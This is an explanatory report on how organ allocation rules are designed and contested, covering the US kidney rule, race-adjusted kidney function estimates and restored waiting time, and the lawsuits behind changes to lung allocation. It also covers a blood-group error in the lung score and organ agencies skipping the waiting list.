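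In November 2025, NHSBT's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads NHSBT's organ donation and transplantation studies. Rowe, a liver specialist, had sat on the working group that updated the score and co-written with Attia the papers that exposed its treatment of cancer and age. The announcement gave no date for a new score. PSC Support has asked that centres keep their freedom to place livers donated after circulatory death until a replacement is running and has proved fair.

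## How the United States rewrote its rule for kidneys

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and a national algorithm allocates about 15,000 kidneys from deceased donors each year. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules under federal oversight. It publishes proposed changes for comment, and its bylaws reserve at least a quarter of board seats for patients, donors and their families. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, has long run the network under a federal contract and owns the software that ranks patients.

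UNOS began rewriting the kidney rule in 2003, and the new version took effect on 4 December 2014. Under the old rule, a young donor's kidney often went to an old patient who would die long before the kidney wore out. Young patients got old kidneys, which failed and left them needing a second transplant. David Robinson, who read thousands of pages of records and interviewed participants, described the process in his book *Voices in the Code* and in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute.

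### Ranking by years of life

The first serious proposal was to rank patients by life years from transplant (LYFT). LYFT uses the same subtraction as the British liver score, but over a whole lifetime, so it strongly favours the young.

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a separate organisation that analyses transplant data, simulated the proposal before anyone adopted it. In the simulation, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties tripled, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

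In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, patients and donors met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the idea. The first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe had made his kidneys last into middle age by looking after himself, and he would rank lower under LYFT because of it. The same would one day be true of his daughters, who had inherited the disease.

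Robinson says the attempt to maximise life-years alone ended after this meeting. Grawe's share of the credit is hard to judge. Robinson also says the committees rejected the proposal because the simulation made its effect on older patients so clear. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report on an earlier seminar by Robinson, dates one version of the proposal to 2008, which would mean the idea persisted after the hearing. The speech and the simulation were probably both necessary, since Grawe gave a reason why the rule was unfair and the simulation showed how many people it would affect.

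The British patient group that objected to the liver score's five-year cap had less luck.

### Age matching and the 2014 rule

The 2011 proposal was meant to avoid taking kidneys away from any age group. It would grade each kidney by how long it was likely to last. The best 20 per cent would go to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest life expectancy. For the other 80 per cent, the computer would favour candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. A 60-year-old would have about the same chance of a transplant as before, but the kidney would usually come from someone of a similar age.

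According to Stanford HAI, the federal government objected that such an explicit use of age would break the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal funds. The OPTN dropped age matching for the 80 per cent and went back to ranking those patients mainly by waiting time. It kept the first half of the plan, so the best fifth of kidneys still go first to the fifth of candidates expected to live longest.

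The rule still takes age into account, because age is one of the facts the OPTN uses to predict how long a candidate will live. The government's objection ended the direct comparison of ages but left age in a statistical score, where fewer people would notice it.

The OPTN also changed how it counted waiting time. Waiting time used to start when a hospital put the patient on the list, which favored people who saw a specialist early. From 2014, it started no later than the first day of regular dialysis, even if the hospital listed the patient years later. Many people with poor access to healthcare immediately moved up the list, and the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly. Robinson treats this change as a side issue in a decade of debate mostly about age and total benefit, but it may have done more for fairness than anything debated.

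### What participation changed and what it cost

Robinson's main claim is that people without technical training can help decide the moral questions inside an algorithm. The kidney case supports this. Grawe didn't need statistics to see what was wrong with LYFT, and the final rule differs from the first proposal in ways that patients had asked for.

Robinson also claims that debate creates opinions as well as revealing them. Over ten years, people who had started far apart came to accept the process and then a compromise. He calls this "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus, and adds that people were "sort of worn down". That makes his claim about debate hard to test, since people stop objecting when they are tired of meetings as well as when they have been persuaded.

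A single case also cannot show that participation was necessary. A small committee of experts with the same simulation might have dropped LYFT too, and the government could have made its legal objection to any committee's proposal. A committee might also have finished in two or three years. The old rule stayed in force until the end of 2014, and every year it allocated thousands of kidneys in a way that nearly everyone involved considered wasteful. Those losses should be counted against the debate, although Robinson does not try to estimate them.

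Taking part also required a lot of knowledge. The OPTN publishes its formulas in full, but the rules ran to about five single-spaced pages, with one formula feeding into another. Robinson could not begin to understand them from the documents alone and had to talk to insiders. He thinks the registry's shared analyses were essential because they saved each participant from having to hire statisticians. He is wary of the advice to "hear from patients", since those who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening tend to have more money and better care.

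Some of the conditions that helped were specific to kidneys. Dialysis keeps patients alive long enough to take part in a long debate, and it puts them in a clinic for about 12 hours a week. The same people met for years, and one activist's doctor was among the policymakers. Nobody could run a process like this for ventilators in the first month of a pandemic.

The most important limit is that participants can only control what they think to discuss. Robinson says that an algorithm directs people's moral attention, so they argue about the choices it makes explicit and overlook the rest. His example is the map of donation zones, which affected a patient's chances more than age, education or ethnicity did but hardly came up in ten years of debate. Another example, which he did not mention in the talk, is the blood test that determined when a patient's waiting time began.

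### How an equation delayed the waiting clock

Patients whose kidneys were weak enough could start to earn waiting time before dialysis. The OPTN's policy, reproduced in the court's opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* on FindLaw, does not mention race. An adult's waiting time starts on the earliest of three dates: registration with a glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 20 or less, the day the GFR falls to 20 after registration, or the start of regular dialysis. Each day of waiting is worth 1/365 of a point.

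The GFR is the number of millilitres of blood that the kidneys filter in a minute. It is difficult to measure, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The first widely used equation appeared in 1999 and multiplied the result by about 1.21 if the patient was Black. Its developers justified this by saying that Black people had more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. A later equation lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

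Suppose the later equation gives a patient an estimated GFR of 18 without the race term. A white patient with that result qualifies. For a Black patient, the laboratory multiplies it:

*18 × 1.159 = 20.9*

The Black patient is over the threshold and accrues no waiting time. To qualify, their unadjusted result has to fall to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159), or to 16.5 under the older equation. If that result falls by two points a year, the later equation delays the start of their waiting time by about 16 months, unless they start dialysis first. Actual delays varied. One study, summarised in DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*, used the rate at which patients' kidney function declined to estimate a median potential delay of half a year.

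People in the transplant system knew from experience that a medical test could put Black patients at a disadvantage. In the 1980s the allocation rule gave a lot of weight to matching proteins between donor and recipient. Those proteins correlate with race, and most donors were white, so the rule tended to favour white patients. The OPTN gradually reduced that weight, and Robinson says that many of the doctors who pushed for this were African American.

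Protein matching earned points in the allocation rule, where everyone could see it, but the race term was in an equation that kidney specialists used for all their patients, and UNOS received only the resulting number. The registry's simulations could not have exposed the problem either if they used the hospitals' figures as reported. One specialist, Toni Martin, questioned the race term in a kidney journal in November 2011, three years before the new allocation rule.

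Those who wanted to keep the race term argued that it made the estimates more accurate, since studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants. Critics replied that an equation with two options, Black and not Black, made no sense for people of mixed ancestry and ignored the variety among Black patients. An average is also a poor guide to how much muscle a particular patient has. In 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force, which in 2021 recommended removing race from the equation. Some people saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). In the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who wanted race removed, recalled "a really heated battle". Her opponents had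 told her that a new equation would not end disparities in kidney disease.

Even a defender of the race term should have worried about its use on the waiting list, because the software only compared the estimate with 20. A doctor who sees an estimate of 21 instead of 18 can take other signs into account.

### Giving the time back

The OPTN banned race-adjusted eGFR results from 27 July 2022. At first the ban helped only patients whose hospitals entered new figures. In December 2022 the board voted unanimously to restore lost waiting time to people already on the list, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. From 5 January 2023, hospitals had a year to search their records and tell patients the outcome. To restore a patient's time, a hospital needed an old test result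 that was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.

Jazmin Evans, a student at Temple University, had been waiting four years for a kidney when her hospital told her that it should have listed her in 2015 instead of 2019, according to WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney*.

By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each, and 51,061 years in total, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. The figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, which compared the trend in transplants before and after the policy began. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings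 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and then declined slowly. The rate for everyone else declined just as slowly but did not change significantly when the policy began, so a general change in transplantation is less likely to explain the rise. Restoring time to one patient moves others down the ranking, but their loss was too small or too widely spread for the study to detect.

The median credit of 1.7 years is much longer than the half-year delay in the earlier estimate. Part of the difference may come from how the OPTN calculated the credit. A patient could recover all the time since the old test, even if no hospital had registered them then. A white patient with the same result and no registration would have earned no waiting time until starting dialysis. The OPTN had good reason to be generous because the inflated results also delayed referrals to specialists, and nobody can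 work out when a particular patient would otherwise have joined the list.

Many patients did not regain any waiting time. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black candidates whom UNOS had identified at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. The hospital restored a total of 298 years of waiting time to 109 of them. It could not find a qualifying test for another 104. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died.

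Nationally, 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, and the rate varied widely between hospitals. Jesse Schold, who led that study, told Glasgow (2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*) that patients with better access to care had probably kept better records of old tests. If so, the corrections favoured the same people as the pre-2014 clock, which had rewarded early access to a specialist. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals employ staff to help patients find results from other clinics.

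The OPTN has continued to monitor the correction, with reviews planned at six months, one year and two years (OPTN, 2024). The reviews were to cover Black candidates' kidney function at listing, their deaths while waiting and their chances of a transplant. In September 2025, after a referral from the committee that checks hospitals' compliance, the OPTN tightened hospitals' continuing duties (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). A review of kidney function at listing, with and without the race term, would have been just as useful in 2014.

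### Who was answerable for the lost years

The researchers who developed the equations added the race term on weak evidence about muscle, but they had no say in the transplant list. According to HCPLive, the laboratories that applied the equations before 2021 typically reported two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Hospitals therefore often had the lower number on the same report. They entered the higher one because that was standard practice, which is the defense Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has made in court.

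I think the OPTN is most responsible for the lost waiting time. It chose the threshold of 20, accepted race-adjusted results, and could have told hospitals which equation to use, as it eventually did in 2022. In June of that year, UNOS said that the race modifier "may have negatively affected the timing of transplant listing". It attributed the modifier to "some eGFR calculations" and did not mention that OPTN policy had allowed those calculations.

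People made every one of these choices and could have made them differently, so there was no responsibility gap. The tracing condition is harder to satisfy, because the relevant knowledge was divided. Kidney specialists knew about the race term, and the policymakers knew what a day of waiting time was worth. Some people on the OPTN's committees belonged to both groups, but the policy gave none of them the job of checking the equation.

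Patients have asked the courts to assign responsibility, with mixed results. Anthony Randall sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles in April 2023. He said the hospital had called him in for a kidney the previous December, kept him waiting for 17 hours without food or drink, and then given the kidney to someone else. In *Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California let his discrimination claims against UNOS go ahead, along with a claim that the hospital had breached its duty to him as a patient. Randall had received a kidney by then. In February 2026 the judge was still considering whether Randall could represent thousands of other patients, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

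A court in Tennessee took a narrower view of UNOS's liability in February 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance, and the court held that it does not apply to UNOS because the government pays UNOS for a service rather than assisting it. Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that a judge in Georgia let a similar claim proceed a year later. The two rulings may not conflict, because the Georgia case was at an earlier stage, which the Tennessee claim had also survived before the judge examined the contract.

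If the Tennessee view prevails, the main federal law against racial discrimination in funded programmes will not apply to the organisation that runs the list. Yet the government used another law that depends on federal funding to stop the 2011 age-matching plan. Hospitals are easier to sue, and the Tennessee court left the discrimination claims against Vanderbilt for trial, according to Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025).

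The plaintiff in that case, Dexter Welch, had a test in September 2011 that put his estimated kidney function at 23 with the race term and 19 without it. He started dialysis in 2018, and Vanderbilt registered him in 2019. In December 2023 his surgeon told him that he had gained 2,417 days of waiting time, worth 6.62 points. He could not use them, because Vanderbilt had made him inactive on the list 14 months earlier, when he became too ill for a transplant.

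## Lawsuits that changed who could get a lung

Dexter Welch and the other kidney patients sued over waiting time they had already lost. Lung patients have sued while still on the waiting list, because no machine can replace the lungs for years the way dialysis replaces the kidneys. In both 2013 and 2017, a lawsuit over one patient led the OPTN to change its national rules within five days.

### Sarah Murnaghan and the under-12 rule

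In June 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, aged ten, was in intensive care at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia with cystic fibrosis. The OPTN ranked lung patients aged 12 and over by a score that combined medical urgency with the likely success of a transplant, but it left younger children out of that ranking. Younger children had priority for lungs from young children, but they were offered lungs from adults only if no adult or adolescent had taken them (GBH, *Girl's Need Breathes Life Into Debate Over Organ Allocation*, 2013).

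Very few lungs come from young children. Sarah's parents said the adult pool was more than 50 times the size of the children's pool, and surgeons can sometimes cut an adult lung down to fit a child. The OPTN (2013) defended separate rules, arguing that young children have different biological needs, particularly in the size and capacity of the lungs they can use.

Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, refused to set the rule aside for Sarah. She said that 40 adults in Pennsylvania were also waiting, and that other children in Sarah's hospital might die without a transplant, according to ABC News' *Federal Judge Rules for Dying Girl Needing Lung Transplant* (2013). She ordered a review of the policy, but Sarah was unlikely to live long enough to benefit from it.

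Her parents sued on 5 June. The same day, in *Murnaghan et al v. United States Department of Health & Human Services* (2013), Judge Michael Baylson of the federal court in Philadelphia ordered Sebelius to make the OPTN stop applying the rule to Sarah. His temporary order let her compete with older patients on the severity of her illness until a hearing on 14 June, but did not award her any lungs. He soon made a similar order for 11-year-old Javier Acosta. According to The Washington Times (2013), Javier's lawyer expected him to die before his twelfth birthday in August, when the rule would have stopped applying to him.

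At an emergency meeting on 10 June, the OPTN's executive committee kept the under-12 rule but let hospitals ask the Lung Review Board, a panel of transplant doctors, to classify a young child as an adolescent. Two days later Sarah received lungs from an adult donor. They failed almost immediately, but she survived after surgeons gave her a second pair on 15 June.

### Whether the judge should have intervened

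The argument for intervening was that the rule rested on old, thin evidence. Sarah's doctor, a specialist in children's lungs, testified that the OPTN had developed the rule almost nine years earlier and that medical experience since then had made it arbitrary, Courthouse News reported. Only 49 children under 12 were actively waiting at any point in the year after the suit, a very small group for building a survival model like the one that ranked adults. The rule probably also helped keep the evidence thin, because doctors learn little about how well young children do with adult lungs if those children rarely receive them.

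The family also had a legal argument. Congress had told the OPTN to address "the unique health care needs of children", and a federal regulation required it to give great weight to medical urgency. No other body could decide the question in time, because Sebelius had declined to act and hospitals could not yet ask the review board to treat a child as an adolescent.

The argument against court intervention is the same as the one against appeals over rank in Britain. The court could identify Sarah but not the patient she would displace, perhaps one of Sebelius's 40 adults. Sarah's first transplant failed, and she received a second pair of lungs within a week of the first.

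Access to the judge was also unequal. According to the family's *Expanded Statement from The Murnaghan Family Regarding Judge Michael M. Baylson's Ruling* (2013), the judge would probably do the same for any other child in his district who asked. A child with the same illness in Texas would have needed a different judge, and parents who knew they could sue and could find a lawyer within days. Sarah's parents had also attracted national press coverage.

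The weakness of the evidence was a good reason to change the rule for every child, but not to begin with the child whose parents had sued. Still, the rule had stood for almost nine years, and the OPTN probably would not have held an emergency meeting without a court order. The new exception was fairer than the order because any hospital could request it.

The exception made less difference than the publicity might suggest. In the first year the review board approved exceptions for 12 children at five hospitals, according to the OPTN's *Proposal for Adolescent Classification Exception for Pediatric Lung Candidates* (2014). Seven of them received transplants, three died, one became too ill and one left the list for another reason. Of the seven, only one received lungs from an adult and one from an adolescent, while five received lungs from children under 12, for which they already had priority.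 The OPTN did not name the child who received adult lungs, but it may have been Sarah, in which case no other child had yet received adult lungs through the exception.

The committee that wrote the lung rules asked the OPTN's board to keep the exception, which was due to expire in July 2014. Of 6,417 comments from individuals, 6,363 were in favour and 18 against. Publicity about Sarah's case probably had a large effect on these numbers. Some opponents said that cutting down adult lungs to fit children had poor or unknown results. Others thought it unfair that a child with an exception had two chances at a transplant, when adults could not ask for priority for children's lungs.

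The Lung Review Board can change where patients rank, whereas Britain's appeals panel for livers can only put them on the list.

### Miriam Holman and the map

In November 2017, Miriam Holman, 21, was on an artificial lung in a New York intensive-care unit with a rare and rapidly fatal form of pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs (Glazier, 2018, *The Lung Lawsuit*). Her hospital's location limited her access to donor lungs. The OPTN divided the country into donor service areas, one for each organ procurement organization, the regional agency that recovers organs. Lungs from an adult donor were offered to every suitable adolescent and adult in the local area before anyone outside it, as the OPTN (2017) explained in a letter to the government. The next offers went to patients within 500 nautical miles.

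New York had some of the longest waits for lungs in the country. Across the Hudson River in New Jersey, much healthier patients routinely received lungs sooner, according to California Healthline's *Lawsuit May Upend Local-First Mentality When It Comes To Organ Donations*. Under a federal regulation, allocation was already not supposed to depend on where patients lived or were listed, except to the extent required by other aims, such as avoiding wasted organs. Allocation boundaries like this one were hard to defend on those grounds, because lungs could easily be transported across the river.

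Holman sued on 19 November, and an appeals court called for immediate action, according to Newswise (2018). The government wrote to the OPTN's president on 21 November. On 24 November, the OPTN replaced the service areas with a circle extending 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital. The change applied to every lung patient in the country.

The OPTN responded to Holman's suit by changing the rule for everyone in her position, which avoided the Murnaghan case's problem of giving one patient a special place. But the change affected far more people, and the OPTN made it in five days, over a holiday weekend, with no time for ordinary public comment. Clive Grawe and the other kidney patients had years to object to a proposal before it became policy, but lung patients in well-supplied areas could lose the advantage of living there without that chance.

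UNOS had its own reason to hurry. In *UNOS Lung Allocation Policy*, its chief executive, Brian Shepard, wrote that it had acted that week to protect the transplant community's ability to shape the policy. In other words, UNOS would rather write a new rule quickly than have a court or the government write one. That kept the decision with people who understood transplantation, but let very few of them take part.

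### Putting a number on childhood

The new circle also had an edge, so a patient just inside it ranked above one just outside it, even if the second was much sicker. Analysts later worked out that, in practice, distance made up 81 per cent of the weight under the existing lung rule, urgency 7 per cent and survival after the transplant 3 per cent, according to the OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*. Probably no one would have chosen those proportions deliberately.

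The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee replaced the zones with a single score, which took effect on 9 March 2023. This approach is called continuous distribution because a patient loses points gradually with distance instead of dropping into a lower group at a boundary. To calculate the score, the computer multiplies the patient's rating on each of several factors by a fixed weight and adds the results.

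To choose the weights, the committee asked the public and its own members to compare the factors in pairs. Public respondents gave the most weight to access for children, at 22.3 per cent of the total. When the committee repeated the exercise in October 2020, its members gave children 31.6 per cent and survival after a transplant 12.9 per cent. With a method from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the committee could also name the results it wanted, such as the fewest deaths on the waiting list without much more travel, and find weights to produce them. Neither vote determined the final weights, which were 20 points out of 100 for children and 25 for survival after a transplant.

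The table shows the maximum for each factor, as listed in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023). It also shows how two invented patients would score for a pair of lungs from a donor with blood group O.

| Factor | Maximum | 11-year-old, group A | 50-year-old, group O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 2.00 | 22.00 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 18.50 | 14.00 |
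| Blood group | 5 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46.55** | **45.46** |

The child comes first by about one point. Without the 20 points for being under 18, she would be almost 19 points behind. Under the rule that Sarah's parents challenged, the adult would have come first.

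Any child listed before turning 18 gets these points automatically, so her parents don't need a lawyer and her doctors don't need to apply to a panel. Being a child is worth four-fifths of the whole range for urgency, and anyone who thinks that is too much or too little can propose another number, which was not possible under the old rule. The committee also kept a route for exceptions, and by mid-August 2023 the Lung Review Board had approved 16 for patients whose blood group, height or antibodies made them hard to match.

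### The blood group O error

Patients with blood group O can usually receive lungs only from group O donors, but group O lungs suit patients of every group. The old rule handled this by generally offering lungs first to patients with exactly the donor's group. The 2023 score dropped that preference and gave points for being hard to match. It turned the share of donors a patient could not use, *p*, into a rating on a steep curve:

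*rating = (100ᵖ − 1) ÷ 99*

Half of all donors are incompatible with a group O patient, so *p* is 0.5. The square root of 100 is 10, which makes the rating 9 ÷ 99, or about 0.09. Multiplied by the weight of 5, that gives less than half a point out of a possible five. Under this curve, only patients who could use almost no donors got most of the points, and no blood group is that restrictive.

The committee had considered giving group O patients more points. It decided against this because simulations in 2021 showed group O transplants rising under every version of the score it was considering, and extra points might have been unfair to everyone else. But the simulations mistakenly allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood group, so many of the extra transplants they predicted could never take place. The real allocation software screened out donors with incompatible blood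 groups, and no patient received mismatched lungs.

The kidney simulation showed how LYFT would affect older patients before anyone adopted it, but the lung simulation reassured committee members about a rule that did the opposite of what they wanted.

The committee had arranged to check transplants by blood group, and the first monitoring report, in July 2023, showed that group O transplants had fallen from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other group had risen. The share of group O lungs that went to group O patients had dropped from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent. Doctors also told the OPTN that group O patients were building up on their waiting lists.

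MIT researchers tested replacements on a corrected simulation, and the committee chose one that gave group O the full five points. The OPTN cut public comment to two weeks, and its board approved the change on 22 September. The change took effect on 27 September, more than six months after the launch but only eleven weeks after the report. NHSBT took much longer to correct its cancer estimates.

In the example, the correction raises the 50-year-old to 50.00 points and the child to 46.80, so the adult now gets the offer even though neither patient's condition has changed.

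Over the next three months, group O patients received 11.6 per cent more transplants, according to the OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. Deaths on the waiting list stayed level or fell for every blood group. The median distance that lungs travelled rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

The number of transplants that group O patients lost is disputed. The OPTN estimated about 35 in its July report and did not raise that estimate in its six-month report, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024). A University of Colorado team that included Jesse Schold calculated 138. The higher figure looks more accurate, because the total number of lung transplants was growing while group O patients' share fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. If they had kept their old share, they would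 have received about 80 more transplants in the first three months alone.

The OPTN found and corrected the error fairly quickly, but it refused to publish its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encouraged people to be candid. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the mistake was "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of the monitoring report. Confidentiality may well help investigators, but the OPTN could have published a full account of the error without naming the people who made it.

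It could not compensate these patients as it had Black kidney patients, because the lung score gives no points for waiting time. David Sperlein, a 62-year-old group O patient in Maryland, finally received lungs in January 2024. His hospital's medical director told the Tribune that Sperlein was lucky, since many patients deteriorate while they wait.

### Five more points for distance

The government has since pushed for distance to count more in the score again. In October 2025 HRSA linked continuous distribution to organ agencies departing from the ranking more often, and the OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes. On 17 November all 12 voting members recommended leaving the score alone while they monitored the departures, which were already declining, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting. They feared that fewer points for medical factors would hurt children, short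 patients and those with blood group O. If the board insisted on a change, nine preferred to raise distance from 10 to 15 points, and three abstained.

Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the 15 points as an emergency action, according to the OPTN (2025) minutes. To make room, it reduced the points for every other factor proportionally, so the points for being under 18 fell from 20 to 18.89 and the maximum for blood group fell from 5 to 4.72.

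Lawsuits also contributed to this change. A HRSA representative told the committee that the OPTN's legal costs were rising at patients' expense, and that the government considered this liability intolerable. She or a colleague also suggested that about two months of data would show whether the change worked. An analyst from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients was less confident, because deaths on the lung waiting list are too rare for a small increase to show up quickly. Patients might also reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of deaths would not show.

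The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups objected that the board had overruled its own specialists without communicating clearly with the public, and asked when people could comment. The board's resolution allowed comment up to six months after the change took effect, and the period closed in July 2026. RT Magazine reported that researchers at the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the new weights and found that they affected nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority patients, with group O patients losing more ground. The change expires twelve months after it took effect unless the board adopts or replaces it. In late November 2026 the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* still described it as a proposal, although the computer was already using the new weights.

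## When American organ agencies skip the waiting list

In April 2024 Marcus Edsall-Parr, aged 15, came first on the match run for a kidney in exceptional condition. His antibodies would attack almost any donor's kidney, so in nearly ten years of waiting he had rarely had a match. The kidney was already in Illinois, where a hospital had planned to use it in a multi-organ transplant, but that operation did not go ahead. LifeGift, the Texas organ procurement organization (OPO) responsible for the kidney, should then have offered it to Marcus. Instead, it let the Illinois hospital give the kidney to one of its own patients. The hospital chose a man in his forties who was 3,557 places below Marcus and had been waiting less than six months.

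His story comes from a New York Times investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran, as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). Transplant professionals call skipping the waiting list allocation out of sequence, and HRSA cited the practice when pressing for changes to the lung score. While British surgeons have very little power to change which patient gets a liver, American OPOs had a great deal of power over who got an organ, and for several years nobody effectively limited it.

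### How an organ leaves the match run

As an OPO works down the match run, every refusal takes time. A kidney can last up to 48 hours on a pump, and kidneys are transplanted after about 20 hours on average. For hearts, lungs and livers, OPOs look for recipients before surgeons remove the organ, so the deadline is the donor's operation.

If OPO staff think they will run out of time, they can make an "open offer". They pick a hospital that seems likely to accept and let it choose the patient. Patients higher on the list at other hospitals don't hear about the organ, and neither do their doctors.

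In Los Angeles in 2023, the OPO OneLegacy made an open offer of a heart after trying only the first two patients on the list. The recipient was 115th and in stable condition. Damon Gault, who was eighth and had been in hospital for months, died six weeks later. OneLegacy told the Times that it had less than 12 hours before the operation and that the hospital it chose was already sending a surgeon for the donor's lungs. The hospital said the heart did not suit its own higher-ranked patients. Both statements may well be true, but Gault's doctors never had the chance to decide whether the heart suited him.

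Staff are supposed to enter a code for each patient they skip. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes, including one for "other". UNOS and the OPTN's Membership and Professional Standards Committee then review the case. According to the Times, the committee closed more than 99.5 per cent of these cases without action, usually because it concluded the organ had been at risk of being wasted. In five years it never went beyond a notice of non-compliance, the mildest step available. Seth Karp, a former member, said the committee consisted largely of transplant doctors and OPO officials policing themselves. Richard Formica, the OPTN's president, replied that its members were volunteers who found it difficult to establish an OPO's motives.

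They also had poor records to work from. Current or former employees of 14 OPOs told the Times how staff obscured open offers. Some phoned doctors directly and logged an offer only if the hospital used the organ. Others always gave "time constraints" as the reason, even when it was false. The OPTN admitted to the government that offers by phone or text were "difficult or impossible" to track, according to HRSA (2025).

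The main problem was that each OPO decided for itself when an organ was at risk, and better records would not have solved it. Mid-America Transplant in St Louis began to require open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the limit to eight hours, and then to six. Staff at LiveOn NY said they turned to favoured hospitals after five hours. In Britain, a written rule sets the threshold for fast-tracking a liver at seven refusals in a row. NHSBT then offers the liver to every centre at once, so its staff cannot favour one hospital.

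### From one organ in 45 to one in five

OPOs allocated about one in 45 transplanted organs out of sequence in 2018 and nearly one in five by 2024, according to He, Thomas and Reed (2026) in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*. They allocated hearts out of sequence less often than other organs, but the number of hearts allocated this way was also rising (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*).

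Researchers have studied kidneys most closely. The figures below come from *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers only kidneys where the donor's other kidney had gone to a patient in the proper order.

| Year | Out-of-sequence kidney transplants | Median place on the match run where skipping began |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 |
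| 2021 | 789 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 |

In 2024, transplants made out of waiting-list order were 22.6 per cent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. In 2020, an organ procurement organization (OPO) typically went through hundreds of patients before it stopped following the list. By 2024, it stopped after about 28 patients, spread over roughly ten hospitals.

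Other studies give lower figures. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* counts 2,931 kidneys in 2023, or 15.8 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because Yu and colleagues also searched the notes staff typed beside the code for "other", looking for phrases such as "open offer" and "aggressive". Even their total may be too low. Some OPOs ask several hospitals to name the highest-ranked patient for whom they would take the kidney. The hospitals then have to enter ordinary refusals for the patients ranked above the one who gets it, so the data do not show that anyone was skipped.

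The practice also varied a great deal by region. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that in 2022 and 2023 the share of kidneys that OPOs placed out of sequence ranged from none to 43 per cent, and that five OPOs accounted for 29 per cent of the national total. Donors and distances differ between regions, but probably not enough to explain this range. The habits of each OPO's managers probably explain a good part of it.

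### Why skipping suited both sides

In 2020 Congress was criticising organ procurement organisations (OPOs) for letting too many organs go to waste. Medicare's regulators decided to grade each OPO and, from 2026, to dismiss the worst performers. OPOs responded by recovering more organs from older and sicker donors. A wasted organ counted against an OPO's grade, but OPOs faced almost no penalty for skipping patients on the waiting list.

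Regulators and insurers watch the share of a transplant centre's patients who survive the first year, and a centre can lose insurance contracts after a few deaths. That gives doctors a reason to refuse the older organs that OPOs are under pressure to place. Anagnostides and colleagues found that centres accept slightly more hearts in May, just after one of the two yearly deadlines for reporting results. Centres may be putting off riskier operations until the new reporting period, but the researchers say the increase could have other causes.

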